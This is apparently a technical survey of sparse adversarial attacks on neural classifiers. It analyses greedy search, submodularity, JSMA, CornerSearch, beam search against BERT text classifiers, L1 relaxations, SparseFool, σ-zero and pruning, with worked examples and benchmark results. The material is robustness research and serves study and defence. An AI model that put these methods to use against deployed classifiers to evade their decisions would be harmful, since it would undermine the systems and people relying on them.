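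Suppose greedy search has made some changes and is still short of the best gain by R. Adding all k features of the best set would close that gap. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of them separately total at least R, so at least one of them gains R/k or more. Greedy search picks the feature with the largest gain, so each round leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k rounds, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e of it.

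The middle step fails when features are complements. In the five-feature example with a budget of 2, the best gain is 3, which comes from changing d and e together. The middle step implies that at least one of them gains 1.5 or more in the first round, but neither gains anything on its own.

Greedy search still happens to reach a gain of 1.9 out of 3 here, just over 63%, but flipping the decision requires a gain of more than 2.5. The guarantee concerns only how far the margin falls, so a search can meet it without crossing the boundary. If the 3 in the margin's last term were 30, greedy search would make the same two changes and achieve about 6% of the best gain.

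With submodular gains, greedy search can make up for its shortfall with extra changes. The same proof shows that 3k greedy changes achieve at least 95% of the best gain possible with k changes. In covering problems, where gains are whole numbers, similar reasoning limits how many sets greedy search needs to cover every element. Suppose the smallest cover of n elements has k sets, and r elements are still uncovered. Those k sets cover all r elements, so at least one of them covers r/k or more. Each greedy round therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the uncovered elements. After k ln n rounds, rounded up, fewer than one element remains, so every element is covered.

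### Two networks with the same decisions

In the Set Cover network, with the sets A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {4, 5, 6} and C = {1, 2, 4, 5}, the margin stays at 0.5 until the chosen sets cover all six elements. The first round of greedy search is therefore a three-way tie. If the search picks A or B, it finds the other in the next round and flips the decision. If it picks C, it has to add both A and B as well. With 100 inputs and only one pair that flips the decision, an arbitrary first choice would belong to that pair 2% of the time.

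If the margin is instead 5.5 minus the number of elements covered, the decision stays the same for every combination of inputs that are 0 or 1, but the margin now falls as more elements are covered. Choosing A or B first lowers it from 5.5 to 2.5, and choosing C first lowers it to 1.5. Greedy search therefore takes C, and then needs both A and B to cover elements 3 and 6. It makes three changes instead of two, even though the reduction in margin is submodular.

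The error can grow with the number of elements. Suppose two non-overlapping sets of 1,023 elements each together cover everything. There are also smaller and larger sets that don't overlap one another, with 1,024, 512, 256 and so on down to 2 elements, and each draws half its elements from each of the original two. Greedy search takes the set of 1,024 first because it is larger by one element. Each original set then has only 511 uncovered elements, so greedy search takes the set of 512 next. This continues until it has chosen ten sets instead of two.

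That is still within the ln n limit, so when the margin counts covered elements, greedy search has the best guarantee that Weng and colleagues' hardness result allows for any fast method. With the flat margin, it has no such guarantee, even though the two networks always make the same decisions on these inputs. Whether greedy search works therefore depends on the scores a classifier gives before its decision changes.

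### Which classifiers have diminishing returns

Lei and colleagues set out to prove that attacks on some text classifiers have submodular gains. One of their theorems concerns a convolutional network, which slides filters along the text. Each filter gives every window of words a number, and the network keeps only the filter's largest number. The theorem requires several simplifications:

- The windows don't overlap.
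- The filters' largest numbers have weights of zero or more in the score the attacker wants to raise.
- The attacker uses only replacements that don't lower any filter's response.
- The network has no softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, and no dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random.

When each window covers one word and each word has one possible replacement, returns diminish because a replacement gains only the amount by which it raises a filter's largest number. If that number is 2, a replacement that produces a 5 gains 3. If an earlier replacement has already raised it to 4, the same replacement gains only 1.

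The theorem as stated also covers windows of several words, but it is false for them. Suppose a filter looks at a two-word window and computes max(0, d + e − 1), where d and e rise from 0 to 1 when their words change. This filter satisfies all the theorem's conditions, yet changing either word alone leaves the output at 0, while changing both raises it to 1. The same term makes greedy search fail in the five-feature example. Diminishing returns can also fail when a word has several possible replacements, because the best one may depend on which other words have changed.

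Lei and colleagues' other theorem concerns a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and updates a hidden state after each one. The theorem requires that the hidden state be a single number, that the weights on that number be positive, and that each further increase in the activation function's input raise its output by less than the one before. ReLU doesn't meet this last condition, because its slope increases from 0 to 1 when its input becomes positive, and tanh meets it only for positive inputs.

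Lei and colleagues attacked a convolutional network with three-word windows and a recurrent network with 512 hidden units, both more complex than the networks in the theorems. Their results therefore show that the attacks can work, but not that greedy search comes within any particular distance of the best attack.

Elenberg and colleagues study a weaker condition, which allows some complementarity. Their submodularity ratio, γ, compares the sum of several features' separate gains with their joint gain. It is the lowest value of

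sum of separate gains ÷ joint gain

over all relevant starting sets and groups of up to k added features. Submodular functions have a ratio of at least 1. If the ratio is lower, the best single feature is guaranteed to close only γ/k of the gap, so greedy search achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best gain. This is 39% for γ = 0.5 and about 10% for γ = 0.1. In the valley example, γ is at most 0.125 ÷ 2, or 0.0625, which gives a guarantee of no more than 6%. In the five-feature example, γ is 0 and there is no guarantee at all.

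They also prove that γ is at least m/M if the objective curves downwards everywhere, like a dome, and its curvature is between m and M in every direction that involves few features. This bound is useful for choosing variables in statistical models, which often have such objectives. ReLU networks consist of flat pieces, so m is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

A single pair like d and e proves that a network's gains aren't submodular. Proving that the gains are submodular, or finding γ exactly, would generally require checking an enormous number of sets, so experiments are the main way to judge how much complements matter in trained networks.

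### What pixel attacks do about joint effects

The JSMA attack, from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), scores pixels in pairs, but this doesn't solve the problem. JSMA tries to move an image into a chosen target class. It looks for pixels where raising the brightness would increase the target class's output and reduce the total output of the other classes. Few pixels do both on their own, so JSMA adds up the gradients of two pixels and checks whether the sums meet both conditions.

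For example, one pixel might have a gradient of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the others combined, while another has −0.5 and −6. The first pixel fails the test because its gradient for the other classes is positive, and the second fails because its gradient for the target class is negative. Their gradients add up to 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair passes, and JSMA gives it a score of 4.5 × 5.9, or about 26.6. JSMA changes the pair with the highest score, recomputes the gradients and repeats.

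Adding two gradients doesn't measure a joint effect. The gradients for d and e are both zero, so the pair's score is also zero. JSMA uses pairs so that one pixel can make up for another's side effects.

The 2015 paper includes an example of complements, a small network that approximates logical AND. Its gradient is small when either input is near 0, and the paper presents this as a sign that such regions are harder to attack. That makes sense if changes have to be small. But L0 ignores the size of each change, so switching both inputs from 0 to 1 flips the output and counts as only two changes.

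Scoring pairs also takes a lot of computation, because a 299 by 299 image has about 4 billion pairs of pixels. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020) left JSMA out of their ImageNet tests in *GreedyFool* because it was too slow.

CornerSearch tests joint effects by running the classifier on random combinations of the most effective single-pixel changes. For a colour image, it tries eight extreme colours per pixel and draws the combinations from the top 100 changes. The draws favour higher-ranked changes, so the top change is 199 times as likely to be drawn as the hundredth. Croce and Hein chose this design over step-by-step greedy search because it can't get stuck after a bad early choice, and because a computer can test many combinations in parallel.

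CornerSearch can solve the five-feature example if its list contains all five features. If d and e are at the bottom of that list, the chances of drawing them are 3/25 and 1/25, so a draw of two features gives {d, e} about 1% of the time. With 1,000 draws, the number Croce and Hein use, CornerSearch would almost certainly find the pair. If the list held only the top three features, it could never draw the pair. A 32 by 32 colour image has 8,192 single changes to rank, so a pixel that has no effect alone is unlikely to make the top 100.

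GreedyFool, an attack by Dong and colleagues, repeatedly computes the gradient at the current altered image, selects the unused pixel with the largest gradient, and adjusts all the pixels selected so far. Once the decision flips, it tries to restore pixels to their original values, starting with those that changed least. It also uses a map of how visible a change to each pixel would be, and avoids the most noticeable changes.

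On ImageNet, with small limits on how much each pixel could change and without the visibility map, removing pixels reduced the average number altered from 537 to 427. The adding stage had therefore selected many pixels that later choices made unnecessary, as expected when some pixels can substitute for others. But removal can't find features that work only together if the adding stage missed them. On the five-feature example, GreedyFool would add a, b and c, then keep all three because removing any one would undo the flip.

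On CIFAR-10, GreedyFool changed a median of 4 pixels, compared with 13 for JSMA. In Croce and Hein's tests on the same type of network, CornerSearch changed a median of 2 pixels, compared with 47 for JSMA. JSMA's two results differ so much that the implementation must matter, so the gap between 2 and 4 is only weak evidence that greedy search misses smaller changes. GreedyFool's visibility map also raises its pixel count. Still, CornerSearch's median means that one or two pixels were enough for about half the images.

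CornerSearch's thoroughness makes it slow. On larger images of 50,176 pixels, it took about 55 times as long as SparseFool, a gradient-based attack. CornerSearch changed a median of 50 pixels, compared with SparseFool's 101, but failed on 7% of the images.

### Greedy search against wider searches

Greedy search keeps one altered input per round, while beam search keeps several and tries adding each possible change to every one of them. The number kept is the beam width. According to the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a width of one gives greedy search, and larger widths find better solutions but take longer.

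*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared these searches on text classifiers, with the same rules for every search about which replacements to allow. Earlier researchers had often introduced a new search and new rules together, so it was unclear which had helped.

They also tested one method that needs less computation and two that are more elaborate. Word ranking measures each word's importance once, for example by deleting it, and then replaces words in order of importance. A genetic algorithm keeps 60 altered texts and repeatedly mixes and modifies them. Particle swarm optimisation also keeps 60 texts, but mixes each one with the best versions found so far.

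These are the results for a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, with replacements from WordNet, a database of English words and their synonyms. The last column includes only reviews for which every search succeeded.

| Search | Success rate | Average runs of the classifier | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 53.9% | 118 | 11.2% |
| Word ranking, by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 9.4% |
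| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% |
| Beam, width 4 | 65.9% | 5,033 | 4.5% |
| Beam, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.7% |

Greedy search, which checks every word again after each replacement, changed about half as many words as word ranking did. Elenberg and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect this, because choosing k features from a single ranking guarantees only γ/k of the best gain, since the top features may all be substitutes for one another. But the number of runs greedy search needs grows with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more words to test in each round and may need more rounds.

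Widening the beam to 8 required 6.5 times as many runs as greedy search and reduced the share of words changed by about 6%. That was one of the largest reductions in 15 comparisons across datasets, classifiers and rules. On short sentence pairs, the reduction was often zero.

Particle swarm optimisation succeeded on many reviews where greedy search failed, so greedy search must have missed changes that would have worked. But particle swarm optimisation used almost 20 times as many runs and changed twice as many words, so it is better for finding a successful change than for finding a small one. Its advantage was also unusually large here. On average, it needed 6.3 times as many runs as the wider beam, excluding one outlier, for a success rate only 1.2% higher.

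When the number of runs was limited, simple methods did best. On Yelp and film reviews, word ranking quickly reached a fairly high success rate, and greedy and beam search overtook it as the limit rose. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation did worse.

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, argue that we can learn little about search from such benchmarks. Under the strictest of Yoo and colleagues' rules, the average word has fewer than one permitted replacement, and words that have any average only 2.6. With so few options, a search can try almost all of them. On film reviews, greedy search succeeded 20.6% of the time with 35 runs, and repeated random replacement succeeded 17.3% of the time with 15.

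When Berger and colleagues removed the similarity rules and allowed any of the 50 nearest words, greedy search flipped the decision every time and random replacement did so 98.7% of the time. Greedy search averaged 1,112 runs of the classifier and random replacement averaged 16, so careful search is wasted effort if the goal is only to flip the decision.

Choosing each word carefully greatly reduces the number of words changed (the L0 count). Random replacement changed 37.5% of the words, and greedy search changed 9.2%. Keeping eight candidates instead of one hardly reduces the count further. A beam search of width 8 changed 8.9% of the words and used more than twice as many runs as greedy search.

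Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers, the type of network that includes BERT, may be approximately submodular. The small difference between greedy and beam search fits that idea, but it could also arise if both missed the same complements. In the five-feature example, a beam of width 3 keeps a, b and c after the first round and ends with the same three changes as greedy search. A beam of width 4 also keeps d or e and finds the minimum in the next round, but by then it has tested all ten pairs, which is as much work as an exhaustive search.

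The same would happen in a larger image. If 782 of its 784 pixels have some effect alone and the other two work only together, the beam must be 783 wide to keep one of that pair. Getting the same result with widths of 1 and 8 is therefore weak evidence about whether such pairs exist.

### What it costs to look two features ahead

Greedy search can find complements if it tests pairs in each round instead of single features. In the five-feature example, it would find {d, e} immediately. The extra cost depends on how many features there are and how many values each can take:

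| Input | Single changes | Pairs of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 784 pixels, one new value each | 784 | 306,936 |
| 1,024 pixels, eight new colours each | 8,192 | 33.5 million |
| 100 words, ten replacements each | 1,000 | 495,000 |

These figures are for one round. For the 100-word text, that round alone would take about 17 times as many runs as particle swarm optimisation used on an average Yelp review.

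A shortlist leaves few enough combinations to test. Lei and colleagues' gradient-guided word attack picks the five words with the largest gradients and tests combinations of their replacements. When it could change up to 20% of the words, it fooled a convolutional classifier of news stories 45.4% of the time, compared with 28.4% for ordinary greedy search, and took about a fifth as long. Some of that gain may come from noise in the classifier's output, which makes the effect of a single replacement hard to measure. Like CornerSearch's shortlist, this one can miss words that the attack needs to change, because it leaves out any word with no gradient.

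Second derivatives, which measure how one feature's slope changes as another moves, can reveal complements in a smooth network without testing every pair. They don't help with ReLU networks, because these are made of linear pieces, where second derivatives are zero. At the starting point of the five-feature example, every second derivative is zero, including the one for d and e.

Testing every pair isn't enough if three features work only together. If the last term of the margin were 3 × max(0, d + e + f − 2), changing any two of those features would have no effect. Looking three features ahead would find them, but a 784-pixel image has about 80 million sets of three. In a Set Cover network with a flat margin, the search may have to look as many features ahead as the minimum change contains, which means trying every support of that size.

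## Replacing the count of changes with a smoother quantity

The L0 count ignores how far each feature moves, so it has no useful slope for a gradient method to follow. Many attacks therefore minimise a smoother quantity that tends to be low when few features change. This relaxation alters how the search measures a change, unlike relaxing a word into a mixture of words, which alters the inputs the search may try.

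### Why L1 is the usual choice

The most common substitute is L1, the sum of the absolute changes. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) calls it a popular convex surrogate for the count. If no feature can change by more than 1, L1 is the largest convex function that never exceeds the count.

Minimising L1 also removes small changes completely. Reducing a change from 0.5 to 0.49 lowers L1 by 0.01, and so does reducing a change from 0.01 to 0. The first reduction lowers squared L2 distance by 0.0099, but the second lowers it by only 0.0001. Removing a small change completely therefore does little to reduce L2, so a search that minimises L2 usually leaves many small changes in place.

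Chen and colleagues' attack, EAD, minimises a weighted sum of a loss, the L1 total and the squared L2 distance. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the loss and the L2 part, then accounts for L1 by shrinking every feature's change by a fixed amount β. Any change of β or less becomes zero, so a feature can leave its original value only if one gradient step moves it by more than β. Unlike in PGD0, strong features can't push out weak ones, but a feature with a weak slope still returns to its original value in every iteration.

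### When L1 and the count agree

Croce and Hein (2021) prove in *Mind the Box* that, for a linear margin, the best use of an L1 budget is to move the steepest feature to the end of its range, then the next steepest, and so on until the budget runs out. Minimising the number of changed features also means sorting them, but by slope times range, which is the most each feature can lower the margin.

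If every feature can move equally far, the two orders are the same, and the change with the smallest L1 total also alters the fewest features. This holds for a purely black and white image, where a pixel can move either by 1 in the useful direction or not at all. In a photograph, a pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1 but fall by 0.9, so the orders can differ.

Suppose a linear classifier has two features, p and q. Feature p lowers the margin by 2 per unit and can move 0.5 units, while feature q lowers it by 1 per unit and can move 2 units. The input reaches the boundary when the margin has fallen by 2.

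| Change | Effect | L1 total | L0 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| p by 0.5 and q by 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| q by 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

L1 is lowest when both features change, but changing q alone is enough. The difference in the number of changed features can be much larger. Suppose one feature has a slope of 1 and a range of 1, a hundred others each have a slope of 1.1 and a range of 0.01, and the required effect is 1. The smallest L1 total is about 0.91 and uses 91 of the small features. Changing only the large feature produces the same effect with an L1 total of 1. Reducing L1 by 9% therefore requires changing 90 more features.

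In some problems, L1 is the same whatever the count. *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems* (Kanzow and Weiß, 2025) gives the example of an investor whose holdings are fractions that add up to 1. If none is negative, their L1 total is 1 whether the investor holds one stock or a hundred. The same happens when a text attack gives weights to candidate words. Every mixture that puts no weight on the original word has an L1 change of 2, so L1 can't help the search settle on a single replacement.

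### A convex measure on a bent classifier

In the five-feature example, the smallest change by L1 uses features d and e, the same pair as the smallest change by count. Raising d and e until their sum is 1.83 brings the margin to zero, because 3 × 0.83 is 2.5. Using only a, b and c takes a total of 2.75, with a and b at 1 and c at 0.75.

No feature here can change by more than 1, so an L1 minimum of 1.83 proves that at least two features must change to flip the decision. But someone who mistook 2.75 for the L1 minimum would conclude that at least three must change.

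A gradient method is likely to make that mistake. With an L1 limit of 2, PGD raises a and b to 1 and stops at a margin of 0.6, just as it does with a budget of two features. The L1 limit does make it easier to get from {a, b} to {d, e}. When d + e reaches 1, at most one unit of the budget is left for a, b and c, so the margin has to rise to at least 1.5 on the way, compared with 2.5 under the L0 limit. Replacing the count makes the set of permitted changes convex, but the classifier's margin is still not convex, and the search can't get from {a, b} to {d, e} by only lowering it.

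SparseFool, from Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, deals with the bend by repeatedly approximating the boundary as flat:

1. Run a fast L2 attack, DeepFool, to find a nearby point on the boundary.
2. Compute the gradient there, which defines a flat surface through that point.
3. Move the steepest feature far enough to reach the surface, or to the end of its range if that comes first. If the surface is still out of reach, move the next steepest.
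4. Run the classifier on the result, and start again from there if the decision hasn't changed.

On the five-feature example, DeepFool moves a, b and c in proportion to their slopes. At the point it finds, d and e still have a slope of zero. Step 3 then raises a to 1, b to 1 and c to 0.75, and a slight overshoot flips the decision, so the loop ends with three features changed. Repeating the approximation helps when the flat surface misses the real boundary, but not when the surface leads to a successful change that is too large. Because step 3 sorts by slope alone, SparseFool would also change both p and q in the linear example.

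The range needs to be checked inside the loop, because clipping the result afterwards can undo the attack. Modas and colleagues tried an L1 version of DeepFool without this check on an ImageNet network. It fooled the network on almost every image by altering 0.037% of the pixels, but clipping the results to valid colours cut its success rate to 13%.

"SparseFool: a few pixels make a big difference" compares SparseFool with JSMA and with the one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search that starts with one pixel and allows more until it succeeds. The table gives the median share of pixels changed.

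| Network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.66% | 4.85% | 9.43% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 1.07% | 2.25% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.27% | 3.91% | 0.20% |

On CIFAR-10, SparseFool changed 11 to 13 pixels where one or two were enough. On VGG-19, it took 0.34 seconds per image, about 300 times as fast as the one-pixel attack. Modas and colleagues acknowledge that SparseFool's solutions are often suboptimal, but say they may be optimal when the input is very close to the boundary, where the flat approximation is most accurate. The one-pixel results come from only 100 images, but the difference in pixel counts is too large to be explained by the small sample.

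Croce and Hein's own attack, L1-APGD, keeps a fixed L1 limit and improves both parts of PGD. Earlier versions projected onto the L1 limit first and then clipped to the valid range, which wastes part of the limit. Suppose two features start at 0 and can rise to 1, the L1 limit is 2, and the gradient step leads to (3, 1). Projecting onto the limit gives (2, 0), and clipping gives (1, 0), which uses only half the limit. The nearest point within both the limit and the valid range is (1, 1). Croce and Hein show how to find that point exactly in about the same time.

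They also show that the best step changes more features than people had assumed. Without range limits, it would put the whole budget on one feature. But if pixel values must stay between 0 and 1 and are spread evenly over that range, each can move by 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 is enough to change more than 24 features. L1-APGD starts with steps that change a fifth of all features and gradually reduces that number. Its stronger form runs 30% of its iterations with three times the permitted budget, another 30% with twice the budget, and the rest with the real limit. The larger budgets help it find a good region, but it still can't move a feature whose slope is zero.

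### How few features L1 attacks change

An L1 limit permits either a few large changes or many small ones. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much L1 attacks depend on large changes. They kept the L1 limit fixed and capped how far any single colour value could move. They measured how widely an attack spread its changes using effective support, which is the squared L1 total divided by the squared L2 distance. If n values change equally, effective support equals n.

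In each of the 18 tested combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network, a cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's success, with a median of 97%. At those caps, median effective support nearly tripled. For L1-APGD on an ImageNet network, a cap of 4/255 reduced the success rate from 89.0% to 85.0% but made effective support more than eight times as large.

Success under an L1 budget is therefore weak evidence that changing a few features would be enough. As the example with 91 small features suggests, spreading a change across many features adds very little to its L1 size when their slopes are similar. The budgets may also have been large enough for most images to leave room for such spreading. Results on adversarially trained networks were mixed. On two networks trained against L∞ changes, L1-APGD lost more than 5% of its successes under every cap that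 Shirian and colleagues tried.

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested Lp norms from p = 1, which is L1, to p = 2 in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. They set the perturbation budget for each p so that accuracy fell to a third of its original level. Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3 rather than at p = 1. They measured sparsity with two indices of how unequal the changes are. These indices largely ignore tiny changes, so an attack can score well on both and still alter every pixel.

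The results changed most sharply between p = 1 and p = 1.01. The two norms are almost identical, but the solvers were different, because L1-APGD works only at p = 1 and the Frank-Wolfe method that replaced it works only for p > 1. On most networks, the Frank-Wolfe attack at p = 1.01 altered fewer pixels than L1-APGD did.

The formula for the solver's steps helps explain this. For p > 1, the best step moves each feature in proportion to its slope raised to the power 1/(p − 1), until the feature reaches the end of its range. At p = 2, a feature with half the steepest slope moves half as far as the steepest one. At p = 1.3, it moves about a tenth as far. At p = 1.01, it moves only (1/2)^100 as far, which is too little to change a pixel's stored value. The count of changes therefore depends on how the solver distributes its steps as well as on the norm it minimises.

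### Smooth versions of the count

A closer substitute for the count should level off, so that a large change costs about the same as a moderate one. Cinà and colleagues use such a function in σ-zero. A feature that changes by t contributes

t² / (t² + s)

where s is 0.001. The contribution is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for one that has moved far. Its slope is 2ts / (t² + s)², which is how strongly the term pushes the search to shrink that change.

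| Size of change | L1 contribution | L1 slope | Smooth count | Slope of smooth count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.091 | 16.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.286 | 20.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.016 |

The slope at 0.02 is almost 1,300 times the slope at 0.5, so a search that follows the smooth count shrinks small changes quickly but barely reduces large ones. Below about 0.018 the slope falls again, reaching zero at t = 0, so the search doesn't bring small changes to exactly zero either.

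This shape corrects L1's error in the two-feature example. The smooth count is about 2 for changing both p and q, and about 1 for changing q alone. It also falls steadily as the search shrinks the change to p and increases the change to q, keeping the effect at 2, so a descent that runs long enough would end with q alone.

That works because p, which has the smaller change, is also the right one to drop. The slope depends only on how far a feature has moved, not on how much the classifier's decision relies on it. When a, b and c are all at 1 in the five-feature example, each has a slope of 0.002, so the search has no basis for choosing among them. Dropping any one of them wouldn't help anyway, because {a, b, c} is irreducible.

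### σ-zero step by step

σ-zero minimises a loss plus the smooth count divided by the number of features. While the old decision holds, the loss is the margin plus 1. Once the decision flips, the loss is 0. The second term never exceeds 1, so any change that flips the decision has a lower total than any change that doesn't. Among changes that flip it, only the smooth count matters.

The attack starts with no change, a step size of 1 and a threshold of 0.3. Each iteration then works as follows:

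1. Compute the gradient of the total.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest entry, ignoring signs, so that the largest becomes 1 or −1.
3. Take a step against the gradient and clip every feature to its range.
4. Erase every change smaller than the threshold.
5. Reduce the step size slightly.
6. Raise the threshold by 1% of the step size if the decision has flipped, and lower it by the same amount if it hasn't.

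As it runs, the attack stores the successful change that alters the fewest features so far. Here are the first three iterations on the five-feature example, where the step size is still almost exactly 1.

| Iteration | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0.05 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | −0.2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2.5 |

The second iteration flips the decision by changing three features, a, b and c. In the third iteration, the loss has no slope, so only the smooth count contributes to the gradient. Its slopes on a, b and c are tiny but equal, and dividing them by the largest makes each one 1. The step then undoes all three changes at once, and the search has to start again.

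The slopes of the loss and the smooth count with respect to d and e stay at zero, so σ-zero returns {a, b, c}. If d and e had the weak slope of 0.05 from the earlier variant, the first step would raise each to 0.05, and the threshold would set both back to zero.

In trained networks, the threshold matters far more than the smooth count alone. Cinà and colleagues removed parts of σ-zero and measured the median number of colour values, out of 3,072, that it changed on two CIFAR-10 networks.

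| Parts in use | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth count only | 3,004 | 3,064 |
| With a fixed threshold | 505 | 144 |
| With an adaptive threshold | 65 | 46 |
| With a fixed threshold and normalised gradient | 32 | 21 |
| All parts | 32 | 20 |

With the smooth count alone, the search altered nearly every value in the image. Normalising the gradient made the adaptive threshold almost unnecessary. No version in this test used the threshold without the smooth count, so the results don't show how much the smooth count contributes.

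Another of their tests suggests that its exact shape isn't very important. On 1,000 images, they varied s from 0.1 to 0.0000001. The slope at a change of 0.5 is about 0.8 for the largest s and practically zero for the smallest. The median count stayed between 12 and 14 on a CIFAR-10 network. On an ImageNet network, it was 5 or 6 until the smallest s, where it rose to 7.

The full attack finds much smaller changes than the other attacks. This table gives the median number of colour values (pixels for MNIST) that each attack changed with up to 1,000 iterations. BBadv starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

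| Network | EAD | FMN | BBadv | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained against L2 and L∞ (2 networks) | 48–49 | 24–29 | 19–89 | 9–16 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ | 90 | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 | 360 | 33 | 17 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 (2 networks) | 768–800 | 34–52 | 22–34 | 20–32 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 460 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| ImageNet, trained against L∞ (3 networks) | 42–981 | 9–58 | 4–31 | 3–23 |

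BBadv comes closest, but it took 232 seconds per image on the ordinary ImageNet network, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero. EAD's counts are high partly because it selects its final answer by L1 or elastic-net size rather than by the number of values changed.

SparseFool did too badly in these tests for L1 to be the only cause. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 57% of images and changed a median of 3,072 values, which is every value in the image. Modas and colleagues had reported 100% success on similar networks while changing about 1% of pixels. The implementation or its settings must differ from theirs, so these results are a poor guide to how L1 compares with a smooth count.

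Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with PGD0, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS under a fixed limit on the number of changed values. σ-zero had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 configurations. With a limit of 24 values on the CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ changes, it succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 73% for Sparse-RS, 66% for Sparse-PGD and 38% for PGD0.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports a less favourable comparison. On CIFAR-10 networks, σ-zero and PGD0 left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as an ensemble of Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS. One reason it gives is that σ-zero is designed to minimise the change, not to succeed within a given budget. The unit may also matter, because the comparison used pixel budgets, while σ-zero as published counts a change to all three colour channels of a pixel as three changes. An ensemble also has an advantage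 over any single attack, because only one of its members needs to succeed.

A smooth count can treat a pixel as one feature. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025), each group of values adds 1 − exp(−r / 2σ²) to the count, where r is the sum of the group's squared changes and σ sets how quickly the contribution levels off. If a group consists of a pixel's three colour values, then once the first has changed a lot, changing the other two adds almost nothing. Groups can also cover neighbouring pixels or overlap. Heshmati and colleagues guarantee only that their method converges to a stationary point, where the slope is zero.

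### Exact penalties

Smooth functions can represent the count exactly. Kanzow and Weiß give each feature a companion variable y, which can't be negative and must be zero if the feature changes. They add a term such as y(y − 2) to the objective. An unchanged feature can have y = 1, which contributes −1, while a changed feature must have y = 0, which contributes 0. Each changed feature therefore raises the total by exactly 1, however much it changes.

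The problem is still hard because it requires either the change or y to be zero. Kanzow and Weiß replace this requirement with a penalty of α times the size of the change times y, and raise α until the requirement holds almost exactly. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a large enough finite α preserves the solutions of the original problem.

With α = 20 and the best y for each size of change, a feature that changes by t adds 1 − (1 − 10t)² to the penalty up to t = 0.1, and exactly 1 beyond that. The slope is 20 just above zero, 16 at t = 0.02 and 0 at t = 0.5. Unlike σ-zero's smooth count, this function keeps its full slope near zero, so minimizing it can remove a small change completely. It gives even less guidance for large changes, because its slope there is exactly zero.

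The objective also contains a weight ρ, the penalty for each changed feature. Kanzow and Weiß note that setting a penalty isn't equivalent to limiting the number of changes, because the best solution under some limits isn't optimal for any penalty. In the five-feature example, the best single change is {a}, with a margin of 1.5, but no value of ρ makes {a} minimize the margin plus ρ times the count. When ρ is above 1.5, changing nothing is best, and when ρ is just below 1.5, {d, e} is best.

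A minimum change can drop out in the same way if one extra feature would lower the margin much further. σ-zero avoids this problem because its loss stops falling once the decision flips. The attack that Kanzow and Weiß tested lowers ρ by 10% at a time until the decision changes, but its loss keeps falling if the margin drops past that point.

They ran three solvers on the same 100 MNIST images and the same network:

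| Solver | Average pixels changed |
|---|---|
| Exact penalty, with a spectral gradient method | 11 |
| Proximal gradient method applied directly to the count | 17 |
| Exact penalty, with a proximal gradient method | 29 |

The first and last minimise the same penalty, but one changes more than two and a half times as many pixels as the other. The network used smooth sigmoid units, so the creases of ReLU networks can't be the cause. A smooth classifier can still have many local minima, and different solvers stop at different ones.

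Exactness doesn't remove those bad local minima. Kanzow and Weiß prove that the version with companion variables has the same local minima as the original problem, one for one. It is also hard to know in advance which solver will avoid them. In their experiments on learning sparse representations of data, the solvers' ranking was the reverse of that for attacking a classifier. The proximal version of the exact penalty found the best solution in about 90% of cases, and the spectral version in about 10%.

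## Refining an answer by pruning, swapping and restarting

A search can also start with a change that flips the decision but alters far too many features, and then make that change smaller. Such a starting point is usually easy to find. For example, one can change the label on a photograph of a dog by replacing every pixel with the matching pixel from a photograph of a cat, but it is hard to choose which of the original pixels to restore.

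### Pruning a change that already works

Backward elimination, or pruning, restores one feature at a time. In each round, it tries restoring each altered feature and keeps the restoration that raises the margin least. It stops when restoring any remaining feature would bring back the old decision. On the five-feature example, it starts with every feature at 1 and a margin of −3.2. Each trial gives the following margin:

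| Round | a | b | c | d | e | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 | −2.3 | −2.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | c |
| 2 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | b |
| 3 | −0.5 | – | – | 1.5 | 1.5 | a |
| 4 | – | – | – | 2.5 | 2.5 | none |

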